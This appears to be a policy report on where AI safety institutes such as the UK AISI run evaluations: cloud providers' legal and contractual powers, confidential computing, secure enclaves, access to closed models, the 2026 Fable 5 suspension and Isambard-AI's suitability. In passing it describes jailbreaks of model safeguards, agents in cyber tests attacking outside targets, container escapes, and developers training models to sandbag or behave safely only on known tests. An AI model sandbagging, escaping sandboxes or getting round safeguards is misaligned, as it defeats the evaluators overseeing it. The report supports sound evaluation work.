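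People outside the cloud provider could also get into AISI's machines. The Atlantic Council reports that cloud companies do not fully disclose flaws in their services that customers don't have to fix themselves, so AISI might never learn that another customer could have reached its machines. Public machines can have such flaws too. In July 2025 researchers found a flaw in Nvidia's software for containers (packages that keep programs apart) that affected users whichever cloud they were on. A university running the same software would presumably have had the same problem.

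### American legal orders

AWS lets customers choose the region where it stores their files, but choosing London would not keep AISI's files from American courts. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American company that receives a valid warrant or court order must produce data in its possession, custody or control, including data it stores abroad. AWS says it will tell the customer about such an order unless the law forbids it.

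The act serves criminal investigations. Prosecutors generally need a judge's warrant for the contents of files, and the company can challenge the order. The act gives Amazon no right to read the files for its own purposes, and nobody can use it to stop a test. Under an agreement in force since 2022, British and American investigators can send orders directly to companies in each other's countries. American investigators may not use the agreement to target people in Britain, but they can still ask an American court for an ordinary warrant against an American company.

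For AISI, the most likely trigger is probably an accident. Some agents in its July 2026 cyber tests acted against outside targets. If an agent on AWS broke into an American company's network, prosecutors might well want the logs. If AISI had encrypted the logs and kept the key, AWS could hand over only scrambled files, because the act does not require a company to decrypt data it cannot read. If the logs were at the University of Bristol, the prosecutors would normally have to ask the British authorities for help, which would give the British government a say.

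### Rules that dangerous tests might break

Under its acceptable-use policy, AWS forbids customers to violate the "security, integrity, or availability" of any network, computer or application. An agent that attacks a mock company inside AISI's own sandbox harms nobody and has AISI's consent. AWS would be unlikely to object, but the policy has no exception for such tests. An agent that escaped and attacked someone else would break the rule. AWS says it may consider a customer's precautions when deciding whether a violation has occurred, which should help an institute that shuts down a runaway test within the hour.

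Google Cloud bans customers from violating other people's legal rights or encouraging others to do so. Microsoft similarly bans using Azure to gain unauthorised access to other systems. A well-contained cyber test should be acceptable on all three clouds, though an institute would be wise to get that in writing.

AWS also has a policy for its AI services that forbids customers to "intentionally circumvent safety filters" or prompt a model to break AWS's rules. Evaluators do this when they test safeguards, usually many thousands of times. If AISI used Bedrock to try to trick Claude into explaining how to make a nerve agent, it would breach the policy unless it had special permission. Because the policy covers AWS's AI services, it probably does not apply to a model that AISI runs itself on rented GPUs.

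AWS's acceptable-use policy does not specifically mention chemical or biological weapons. It bans activity that threatens or promotes "violence, terrorism, or other serious harm", which an official test does not do. The practical obstacle is filtering. AWS warns public-sector customers in *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* that models may refuse sensitive requests and that its filters may block them. An evaluator that left the filters on would be testing them as well as the developer's model.

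Bedrock also gives the evaluator less privacy than a plain rented machine. AWS may scan for activity that breaks its own rules or the model developer's, and in limited cases it may store or review prompts and replies, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Such a scan could easily flag a biological test. An evaluator with very sensitive questions would do better to host an open-weight model itself, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

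AWS's service terms require a customer that runs a benchmark or "comparative tests or evaluations" of an AWS service to give AWS everything it needs to repeat them. AWS presumably had speed tests by rival companies in mind. But Bedrock is an AWS service, so Amazon could argue that an institute testing models on it must hand over its secret questions.

The other clause covers services that AWS releases as previews. AWS treats information about them as confidential, including what customers observe in their own tests, and customers may use those observations only internally. An institute that tested a preview version of a model on Bedrock might therefore have no right to publish the result. It could probably negotiate an exemption from both clauses if it noticed them.

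### How a provider could stop or slow a test

Cloud companies run their machines through a control plane, the software that starts and stops them, measures their use and controls who can log in. If AWS suspended AISI's account, any test AISI was running there would stop, even though every processor still worked. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026) describes the same problem at a national scale. Oxford researchers estimate that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. They warned Parliament that if foreign cloud companies or their governments restricted access, servers on British soil "could become unusable".

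AWS's standard terms would allow it to do the following.

| AWS's power | Notice it has to give | Effect on a two-week test |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account that it reasonably considers a security risk or a source of legal liability | None beyond telling the customer | The test stops at once |
| Remove content that it reasonably believes breaks the law or its rules | Two business days, or none if the content is illegal or threatens the service | AISI could lose its attack code or mock targets |
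| End the contract because a government asks it to | None beyond telling the customer | The test stops, and AISI has no guaranteed right to retrieve its files |
| End the contract for any reason | 30 days | The test can finish, but later ones have to move |
| Raise prices | 30 days | None |
| Withdraw an important feature | 12 months in most cases | None |

The power to end a contract at a government's request is the most worrying for AISI. AWS does not limit this power to legally binding orders, so a request from the US government would be enough. An institute can guard against losing files by keeping copies of its questions, logs and sandbox designs elsewhere. It can do less about a sudden suspension, because rebuilding its sandboxes would take time.

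Government customers may have different contracts, but older examples show little special treatment. The terms AWS (2022) filed for British public bodies promised 12 months' notice before it withdrew a service, unless giving notice would be "economically or technically burdensome". The terms AWS (2020) used for US federal agencies buying through a reseller made access conditional on following the acceptable-use policy and left out AWS's guarantees of service quality. AISI and CAISI may well have negotiated better terms.

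A provider could also slow a test without suspending anything, because it decides who gets GPUs first when they are short. Ramzanali reports that the US Federal Trade Commission found one hyperscaler had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a large AI partner. An evaluator would find such favouritism hard to prove, because customers cannot see who is ahead of them in the queue or why.

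Moving a rented machine into the institute's own building would not help much. Under Outposts, the AWS product that offers this, AWS still owns the equipment and can remove it if the customer breaks the terms. Normally only AWS staff may repair or move it, and the customer has to let them in promptly.

Heim and colleagues say a provider can easily cut off an account but cannot currently block the use of one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If Amazon wanted to stop only AISI's tests of Claude, it would have to identify them from clues such as network addresses, or suspend the whole account, which could raise questions.

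### Whether a provider would use these powers

Cloud companies have good reasons to watch dangerous tests. AISI's tests have agents try to break into computers, using machines that share a network with banks and hospitals. If AWS saw one of those machines scanning a stranger's network, it ought to stop the scan before finding out whose agent was responsible. A publicly owned supercomputer needs a similar rule, and a university running one might apply the rule sooner than Amazon would, because it has less experience of such tests.

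A cloud provider can learn enough from its own records to act against a government customer, and can then switch off selected services. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had reviewed its own business records without reading the customer's content. Microsoft acted on ethical grounds and under public pressure, so the case does not suggest that it would interfere with a government evaluator's test to protect its investment in an AI developer.

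Sabotaging a test for money would be far riskier for Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Amazon, for example, could not be sure that interfering would prevent a harsh report on Claude. If an engineer revealed the interference, Amazon could lose government contracts and face lawsuits and perhaps criminal charges. Reading the questions would be safer than stopping the test, because AISI might never find out. But the developer would benefit only if it trained on the questions, and the developer of a closed model already receives them as prompts.

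Petty favouritism seems more plausible than sabotage. A manager might give a new shipment of GPUs to Anthropic before AISI, or a security team might be slower to restore a suspended account because nobody senior was pressing for it. Neither would need a conspiracy or leave much evidence. A lack of public complaints from evaluators would therefore be only weak evidence that such delays don't happen. It would be stronger evidence against sabotage, which an institute would probably notice and report.

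The rules can also affect an evaluator that never breaks them. An institute that isn't sure whether AWS permits a test may choose a milder one, or ask AWS for permission, which would reveal its plans.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing closes the largest gap in the privacy of a rented test, the unprotected memory. Special features in the processor keep data encrypted while a program uses it and let the customer check which program is running. If AISI used it to host an open-weight model, it would work roughly as follows:

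1. AWS or another provider starts a virtual machine in the processor's protected mode. The processor creates an encryption key that never leaves the chip and uses it to scramble the machine's memory. The provider's own software, which normally has power over every virtual machine, sees only the scrambled version.
2. The processor computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the software that the machine has loaded. It signs the fingerprint with another key, which the chip maker has built in or certified. The GPU produces a similar signed report about itself. This step is called attestation.
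3. AISI checks both signatures against the chip makers' certificates and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. If someone has added a program that copies the questions, the fingerprint will not match.
4. If everything matches, a key server that AISI runs outside the cloud sends the key to its files. The key travels through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected memory.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the questions and the model. It encrypts whatever it passes to the GPU, which blocks outside access to its own memory.
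6. The machine encrypts the logs before it saves them, and AISI's server stops issuing the key when the test is over.

AWS describes Bedrock's security model as "zero operator access", which is a promise about how it has designed the service. With attestation, AISI would not have to take the provider's word that nobody is looking at its data, because it could check a signed report from the hardware before releasing any secrets.

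AISI would still have to trust the makers of the hardware. The GPU's signature comes from Nvidia, which owns part of Anthropic and develops its own models. To abuse that trust, Nvidia would have to deliberately build a weakness into its chips, which would endanger its whole business. AISI would also need to check its own software for bugs, because attestation proves only that the expected program is running.

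Physical attacks are a more serious weakness because the cloud company houses the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a cheap device attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors in protected mode. Chip makers generally do not promise that their processors will withstand this kind of attack. A rogue technician could conceivably try it, but a company that did it to a government customer would find it hard to pass off as an accident.

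Confidential computing also leaves the billing and network records visible, and does nothing to keep the machine switched on. Nor would it keep questions from the developer of a closed model. (Developers can use the same technique to protect their weights on an outsider's machine.)

The slowdown depends mostly on how much data moves in and out of the GPU. A model that stays in one GPU's memory usually runs only a few per cent slower, because short prompts and replies take little time to encrypt. Loading the model takes noticeably longer. Large models need several GPUs, and Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include CAISI's H200s, do not encrypt the direct links between them, although the newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, do. For a two-week evaluation, the slowdown would matter much less than the engineers' time, since AISI would have to run the key server and update its list of expected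 fingerprints whenever it changed its software.

### Remedies short of ownership

The quickest remedy is a better contract. An institute that rents from a company with a stake in a developer could ask for:

- written permission for cyber, biological and safeguard tests, so that nobody has to interpret the general rules in the middle of one
- a named person to call before any suspension, and a promise to isolate the offending machine instead of the whole account
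- a reserved number of GPUs, with a penalty if the provider gives them to someone else
- a ban on sharing the institute's usage records with staff who deal with AI investments or models
- an exemption from the benchmark and preview clauses
- the right to retrieve its files however the contract ends

Under its standard agreement, AWS accepts no liability for a service being unavailable and caps other claims at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. AWS also rejects any terms that a customer adds unilaterally, so AISI would have to negotiate a separate contract to get different terms. A government that spends heavily on cloud services has a reasonable chance of getting one. But even a good contract mostly provides compensation afterwards, which would not make up for a missed test that AISI had to finish before a model's release.

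Ramzanali proposes two laws that would go further. The first, a neutrality rule, would apply to access, price and quality in the cloud the principle that American railway companies have had to follow since 1887, which is to treat similar customers alike. His draft bill would stop providers from reserving scarce capacity for favoured customers and make them publish their policies on refusing service and prioritising customers. The publication requirement would help an evaluator most, because the evaluator could then see what priority it had. The neutrality rule would protect only "similarly situated" customers. Amazon could argue, with some justification, that an institute renting 64 GPUs for two weeks is not in the same position as Anthropic, which has committed to spend many billions.

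His second proposal is to separate the cloud businesses from their parent companies' AI businesses, much as Congress stopped railways from owning coal mines in 1906. AWS would become independent of Amazon, with no shared staff or directors. This would address the motive directly, which a contract cannot do. But an independent AWS would still earn a great deal from hosting Anthropic and would want to keep it as a customer. Its conflict of interest would be weaker, more like that of Nebius or CoreWeave. Both proposals are sample legislation for Congress, so a British institute could not count on either.

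In July 2025 an inquiry group at Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that competition in the cloud market was not working well. Its inquiry was mainly about the cost of switching providers and about Microsoft's software licences. The group recommended that the authority consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow the authority to set rules for each company. By May 2026 AWS had included a "UK Switching Addendum" in its terms for eligible accounts. Cheaper switching would make it easier for AISI to keep a second provider ready, but it would not make it easier to find one without a stake in Anthropic.

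Other regulation could make an evaluator's position worse. Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to help governments supervise AI developers by checking customers' identities, classifying large AI jobs and asking customers to declare each job's purpose. The proposal is aimed mainly at the huge jobs that train new models, so most evaluations would be far too small to be covered. But an institute that fine-tuned a very large model might be covered, and without an exemption it would have to tell a company that owns part of a developer what it planned to do.

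## Whether owned hardware gives evaluators access to closed models

Owning a supercomputer gives an institute little more access to closed models than any other customer has, because the developers keep the weights. If AISI moved its whole platform to Isambard-AI, its control program would still send each prompt for Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini to a computer chosen by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A better contract with AWS would not change this, since it would cover only the machines that an institute rents for itself.

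### What the developer controls

The developer can keep a record of the test. Anthropic stored customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An institute testing safeguards sends mostly such attempts, so its prompts are the ones Anthropic would most want to read. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current ways of giving outsiders access do particularly little to protect the evaluator's secrets.

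A developer could train its model to do well on the questions, or to do badly on them if a low score would be useful, as on a test of hacking skill. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the second possibility as a reason to hide the questions, along with the risk that a developer trains a model to behave safely only on tests it knows.

The developer also controls which system answers the evaluator's prompts. It can add a filter, change the hidden instructions or swap in a newer version under the same name, and the evaluator sees only the replies. Suppose OpenAI gives AISI an early version of a model and then trains it for another two weeks before release. AISI would have tested a version that the public never uses. It could repeat some tests afterwards and compare the scores, but that would be too late to warn anyone before the release.

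Finally, the developer can limit how many prompts an evaluator sends per minute, or close the account.

### Five ways to reach a closed model

The table lists the possible arrangements roughly in order of how much independence they give the evaluator.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | What the developer sees | Who can end the test | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Developer | Prompts and replies | Developer | Any paying customer |
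| Special pre-release interface | Developer | Prompts and replies, and who sent them | Developer | AISI's and CAISI's tests of Claude |
| No-logging agreement | Developer | Prompts while the model processes them, but it promises not to keep them | Developer | Google's agreements with outside testers |
| Neutral enclave | A protected machine that neither side can look into | Only what both sides have agreed to release | Whoever hosts the machine | None that is fully neutral |
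| Weights on government hardware | Government | Nothing, unless the government shares it | Government | OpenAI's models at Los Alamos, for research |

Unlike a special account, an ordinary one opened without AISI's name would keep the developer from knowing which prompts came from an evaluator, and AISI would be testing the service everyone else uses. But AISI would have to wait for the model's release, and the safeguards would hide much of what the model could do.

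A special interface solves both problems if the developer agrees to provide one. Anthropic let both institutes test several successive versions of one of its safeguard systems, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

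Evaluators need this help even when they are mainly studying an open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with leading American closed models on an attack against a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models six or seven times. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity* that the institutes tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off, which presumably required the developers' cooperation.

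Under a no-logging agreement, the developer also promises not to record the evaluator's questions. Google says such promises have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential, but a prompt could still end up in training data by accident. Under all of these arrangements the model stays with the developer, so the developer has the same powers whoever owns the evaluator's machines.

### Trials of secure enclaves

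A secure enclave uses confidential computing to hide data from the machine's operator. In principle, a developer could load its model weights into an enclave and an evaluator could load its questions, without either seeing the other's data.

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how it worked:

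1. AISI and Anthropic each kept their material on their own servers and gave the other a fake version to write code against.
2. A researcher wrote the test and submitted the code.
3. Both organisations read the code and approved it.
4. An enclave on Microsoft Azure, with an Nvidia H100 GPU, fetched the real model and questions through encrypted channels.
5. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

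The trial used GPT-2, an old model whose weights are public, in place of Claude, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of AISI's test, so neither side risked anything secret. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was already on the same call. The trial is therefore better evidence about the approval process than about whether the technology could protect a valuable model.

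In 2026, Google let two outside bodies test its closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave, without showing Google their prompts or seeing the model's weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the tests in August. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore, so a government evaluator has now tested a closed model this way.

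The machine was not neutral, because Google developed the model, owned the cloud, and ran the services that signed and checked the report meant to prove what the enclave was running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), half of whose authors work at Google, acknowledges that this means placing more trust in the company. It does not report how Gemini scored.

Another weakness was that AVERI could not fully inspect Google's code. The design lets each side hide parts of its program if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google's program for running Gemini used functions that Google has not published, and replacing them would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Its questions were probably safe, since Google would have had little to gain from stealing them in a trial meant to build trust. An institute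 with secret tests of bioweapons knowledge might reasonably want stronger protection.

The pilot was also small. Flash-Lite fitted on a single GPU, but the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues list protected clusters as future work. AVERI sent prompts and marked the replies. An agent test would also need a sandbox, either inside the enclave or connected to it, which would give both sides more code to approve.

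Publicly owned hardware could help. The designers of the 2024 trial said that either party, or an outsider, could host the enclave, and only the host can switch it off. If AISI hosted one on a public machine, it would have that control and would not need a cloud company. However, AISI could not simply copy either trial on Isambard-AI, because both relied on protection built into AMD's or Intel's processors, and Isambard-AI's chips pair each GPU with an Arm-based processor from Nvidia.

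Moving the enclave from a commercial data centre to AISI's building would also make physical attacks such as TEE.fail a concern for the developer instead of the evaluator, because the developer would then have to trust AISI with the hardware.

The US standards agency NIST has an agreement with OpenMined to use the same software for evaluations that protect both the developer's secrets and the owner of the test data.

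### Weights on government hardware

Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that it could keep its questions secret. They say some evaluators do get weights for other work, such as studying a model's internals, but these are mostly people with close ties to the developer, including its own employees.

The best-known case of a closed model on a government machine is at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In January 2025, the laboratory announced that OpenAI would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that the laboratory planned to move to a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratory reported that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on that network by late August.

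The weights must have been on Venado, at least in its memory, because the laboratory says that o3 ran on the machine's own GPUs. It is less clear who controlled the weights, since none of the three announcements mentions custody. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* says that OpenAI itself would deploy the model, working with Microsoft. OpenAI could have delivered the files encrypted and sent its own staff to manage them, or it could have handed them over completely.

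Scientists from three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, were to use the model for research on problems such as how plutonium ages, not to test the model itself. Los Alamos also mentioned "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats", which could include some work on AI safeguards but probably means biosecurity in general. The laboratory had assessed the reasoning of OpenAI's earlier o1 model, but describes that as a previous project.

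Isambard-AI could almost certainly run a model like o3 if OpenAI supplied it, because Venado runs o3 and has 2,560 Nvidia GH200 superchips, fewer than half as many as Isambard-AI has of the same type. But seven months passed between the announcement and the laboratory's report that o3 was running. Moving the machine to its new network took part of that time, and later models might arrive sooner. An evaluator with two weeks before a release would need a secure machine already set up and the developer's agreement to send each new model to it.

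CAISI may come closer to running closed models on government machines under its May 2026 agreements, which allow testing in classified environments with staff from other parts of the government. NIST says that developers often "provide" CAISI with models that have weaker safeguards, but this could mean giving access through a private interface rather than handing over files. If the weights never reach government machines, the developer or its cloud company still runs the model, even when the testing is classified.

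### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that a foreign evaluator has little control over its access to a closed model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. In the weeks before, AISI, the US government and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards.

On release day, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, wrote that his team had found a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) within a few hours of getting access. After two more days, they had extended it to some multi-step cyberattacks. He called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would work on almost any request, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

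On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive requiring it to cut off access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not quickly identify which users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that it involved a jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that revealed a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding.

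Amazon had reportedly found the jailbreak. SiliconANGLE cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's findings had alarmed the Commerce Department, and *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, from informationmatters, describes Amazon as one of Anthropic's trusted testers and its largest investor. This counts against the expectation that a cloud company will protect its investments. If the reports are right, Amazon disclosed a flaw in Claude despite its stake in Anthropic, though it may not have foreseen how strongly the government would react.

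On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for a list of US organisations. On 30 June it withdrew the order, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Accounts differ on what had changed. According to informationmatters, Anthropic had added a safeguard against the technique, while SC Media UK links the restoration to new checks on users' nationality.

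AISI probably lost access to both models for more than two weeks, unless the US government privately gave it permission. The order, as Anthropic described it, covered every foreign national, which would include AISI's British staff, and Anthropic mentioned no exception for the institute. The clearance of 26 June went only to American organisations.

Owning computers would not have shortened the interruption, because the order applied to the models. Only a copy of the weights in Britain could have kept a test running, and Anthropic would have needed a US licence to send one. The US government might also have demanded that AISI stop using the copy. A British minister could have refused, but Britain might then never have received another copy.

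Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a leading developer negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic machines where they can, and keep open-weight models in reserve. A reserve model suits a hospital or a bank, which needs a capable system but may not need a particular one. It is of little use to an evaluator whose job is to test Fable 5. That evaluator would have to rely on the guarantee of access, which a government that can suspend a product within hours could presumably suspend too.

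AISI's position weakened that autumn. It had been the only body outside the US to receive Claude Mythos for testing, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. But when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, no organisation outside the US had access. This was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

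The loss of access affected only some models. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic later that month to let US agencies go first, an official said this was its policy for "every new frontier model". By October, AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express.

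The American government had prepared for such a queue before the June order. An executive order of 2 June set out a voluntary scheme that let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before the developer showed it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. If the developer released the model soon after that, AISI could have less than the two weeks its lightest tests may take.

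European law gives evaluators a stronger claim. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through an interface or other technical means, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The act does not expressly require developers to install their weights on the Commission's machines, so a developer could still run the model itself during a test.

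### The risk of theft

Developers object that someone could steal weights that leave their control. A thief with a copy could run the model indefinitely, remove its safeguards and sell it, and the developer could not revoke the copy. Trask and colleagues also cite the money developers have spent on training and the trade secrets in the files. Unreleased models without safeguards, which evaluators most want, would be among the most damaging to lose.

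The risk of theft is a good reason to be careful about where weights go, but developers already put them on other organisations' hardware. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI was willing to put o3 on Venado. Each new site gives thieves another target, and a small institute has less practice at guarding weights than a cloud company whose business depends on security. However, a developer that keeps its weights also controls who tests the model and when. An institute that is refused the weights on security grounds cannot easily tell whether security is the only reason.

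There may not yet be an agreed standard for a host to meet. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts, including some from the leading developers, on how outsiders could safely get access. A government that wanted to hold weights would probably need at least:

- a machine, or a sealed-off part of one, that no other project uses and that has no open connection to the internet
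- staff with security clearance, none of whom can copy the files alone
- encrypted storage, with a key that the developer helps to control until the test begins
- sandboxes that keep the tested model from reaching its own weights or the outside world
- a tight limit on how much data can leave, and a way to prove afterwards that the files are gone.

Limiting outgoing data is cheap and effective because model weights are so large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights would fill 5.6 terabytes. If the only line out of the building carried 10 megabits a second, a thief would need about 52 days to send them, which should give staff time to notice. The same line could carry more than 100 gigabytes of test logs a day, which is plenty for text. The limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so the guards and the rule against working alone matter just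 as much.

Isambard-AI falls well short of these requirements. It covers only the lowest British security classification, and hundreds of research projects share it. AISI would also have to reassure developers about its July 2026 cyber tests, in which some agents acted against outside targets. A separate secure machine would be easier to defend, but it would sit unused between tests.

CAISI would struggle to pay for a machine of its own. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and no permanent director, and that the government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But it could ask to borrow a machine like Venado, which is on a classified network and has already run a closed model. AISI has more money, but it would have to find a British host with that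 level of security and then persuade both the developer and the US government to let the weights be sent to Britain.

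## Whether a national supercomputer suits evaluation work, and what it costs

Developers keep closed models on their own machines, but an institute could test an open-weight model entirely on a public supercomputer. A test using 64 of Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs for 30 days would take 46,080 GPU-hours (64 × 30 × 24), or about 0.1% of the 47.7 million the machine could supply in a year. AISI could run such a test every month and use just over 1% of the machine's annual capacity. Isambard-AI is therefore large enough for tests of this size, but it is less clear whether AISI could get the GPUs when it needed them, or whether a machine built for research suits the rest of the test.

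Sixty-four GPUs is a realistic number for running the largest open-weight models. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 59 of Isambard-AI's GPUs. Compressed versions need fewer GPUs, and GPT-OSS-120B, a much smaller open-weight model from OpenAI, fits on one.

### Running the model

Isambard-AI handles inference well. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), the part of the university that runs the machine, gives a worked example in *Distributed vLLM Inference*. One node with four GPUs ran GPT-OSS-120B with up to 512 requests at a time and produced about 17,900 tokens a second, or 1.5 billion a day at that rate. An agent test would run more slowly because the prompts grow longer as the agent works and the model often has to wait for the sandbox.

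The difficulty is keeping the model running. On a rented machine, AISI could start a model server and leave it on for the whole month. On Isambard-AI, all work must be queued as separate jobs, and the machine frees the nodes when each job ends, according to BriCS's *How Isambard works*. Ordinary jobs can last at most 24 hours. BriCS's *Job scheduling* explains that longer jobs would make other users wait and would delay security patches.

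A 30-day test would therefore need at least 30 jobs in a row. The scheduling software can start one job when another ends, but each new job may have to queue, reload the model and send the model's new location to the control program. AISI's engineers could automate most of this. If a single attempt by an agent lasted more than a day, they would also have to save its state and resume it on another node, which would be harder.

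BriCS sets aside a small pool of nodes for people who cannot wait. A job there can use up to 16 GPUs for eight hours, at a 50% premium, and each user can run only one job. That is enough to check that a new model loads properly, but BriCS forbids large volumes of work in the pool.

BriCS treats all users equally in its main queue, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. AISI could avoid the queue with a reservation, which holds certain nodes for one user between fixed times. *Isambard-AI*, the designers' 2024 paper, includes plans for reservations. A permanent reservation of 64 GPUs would let AISI start within minutes, but other researchers could not use those GPUs between tests.

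### Building the sandboxes

The sandboxes suit the machine much less well. Isambard-AI's ordinary processors are Arm chips, while most company servers use x86 chips, the type that Intel and AMD make. Programs built for x86 do not run directly on Arm. AISI would have to rebuild any mock company network built from x86 machines, and the new version might be a different test, because some attacks depend on the exact instructions a processor runs. AISI could instead use software that imitates an x86 chip, but the sandboxes would then run slowly.

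BriCS does not allow Docker, a popular tool for building sandboxes. The main substitute, Apptainer, can convert Docker's files, but the files still have to work on Arm processors. Users also cannot get administrator rights on the nodes, so AISI could not install its own virtual machine software in the usual way.

This matters most in cyber tests. A container shares its host computer's operating system, so an agent that finds a flaw in that system may escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which makes escape harder, and AISI used virtual machines in its July 2026 tests. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, a paper by the designers of Isambard-AI's security, says they could not readily use virtual machines to keep users apart because users need the full speed of the hardware. AISI could at least reserve whole nodes, so that an escaped agent would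 not land beside another project's work. The network hardware also keeps different groups' traffic separate.

A sandbox on Isambard-AI also wastes GPUs, because users must request at least one GPU, with its 72 processor cores, even for a job that needs no GPU. AISI could reduce the waste by putting many containers in one job.

The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* forbid sending malicious software or trying to breach the system's security, and BriCS's *Acceptable use* bans anything that the Computer Misuse Act prohibits. Neither has an obvious exception for an agent attacking a mock target. AISI would need Bristol's written permission for such tests, just as it would need Amazon's. The university can also halt any program to protect the system.

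It would be simpler to run only the model on Isambard-AI and keep the sandboxes on x86 machines elsewhere, but if AWS hosted those machines, Amazon could still stop the test. The Bristol site has a few x86 nodes, but BriCS offers them for comparing types of hardware and says they are unsuitable for production work.

### Logging in and keeping secrets

Under the 2024 design, AISI staff relied on a cloud company's services even to log in to Isambard-AI. Most researchers prove who they are through their universities. Government bodies, including AISI, did not belong to that system, so their staff would use a backup called an "Identity Provider of Last Resort", which ran in a public cloud. The software that issued every user's short-lived login certificate also ran in the cloud. The cloud company was probably Amazon, since Williams and Alam placed the administrators' accounts in AWS.

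If Amazon had suspended that account, jobs already running could have continued. But once the certificates expired, nobody could have logged in to start the next day's job, and a 30-day test would soon have stopped. BriCS still offers accounts of last resort, though it does not say who hosts them now. The university could move the login service to its own computers fairly cheaply, and this would probably make AISI more independent than buying extra GPUs would.

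Isambard-AI hides each user's jobs from other users, so other researchers could not see AISI's. The university that runs it may share details of a project or its material with UKRI, the public research funder, which gives it more freedom to disclose than AWS has under its standard agreement. UKRI has no stake in a developer, but AISI would still want to limit who knew about a secret test.

The university's other terms also suit academics better than evaluators:

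- Users must publish the useful results of their research, which AISI could not safely do with every biological test.
- They may handle material marked Official-Sensitive only if they add adequate protection themselves.
- Nobody backs up their files.
- The university promises no particular level of availability and generally limits its liability to £1,000.

These terms apply to ordinary projects, which need a UKRI grant unless the university agrees otherwise in writing. AISI presumably has its own agreement. It could also encrypt its files with its own keys, as it could on AWS, which would be sensible because the designers were still working on encryption inside the supercomputer in 2024.

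### Who gets time on the machine

BriCS runs the machine but cannot give a project more hours or move its start date. UKRI and the responsible ministry make those decisions. By October 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) had taken over DSIT's role in allocating time.

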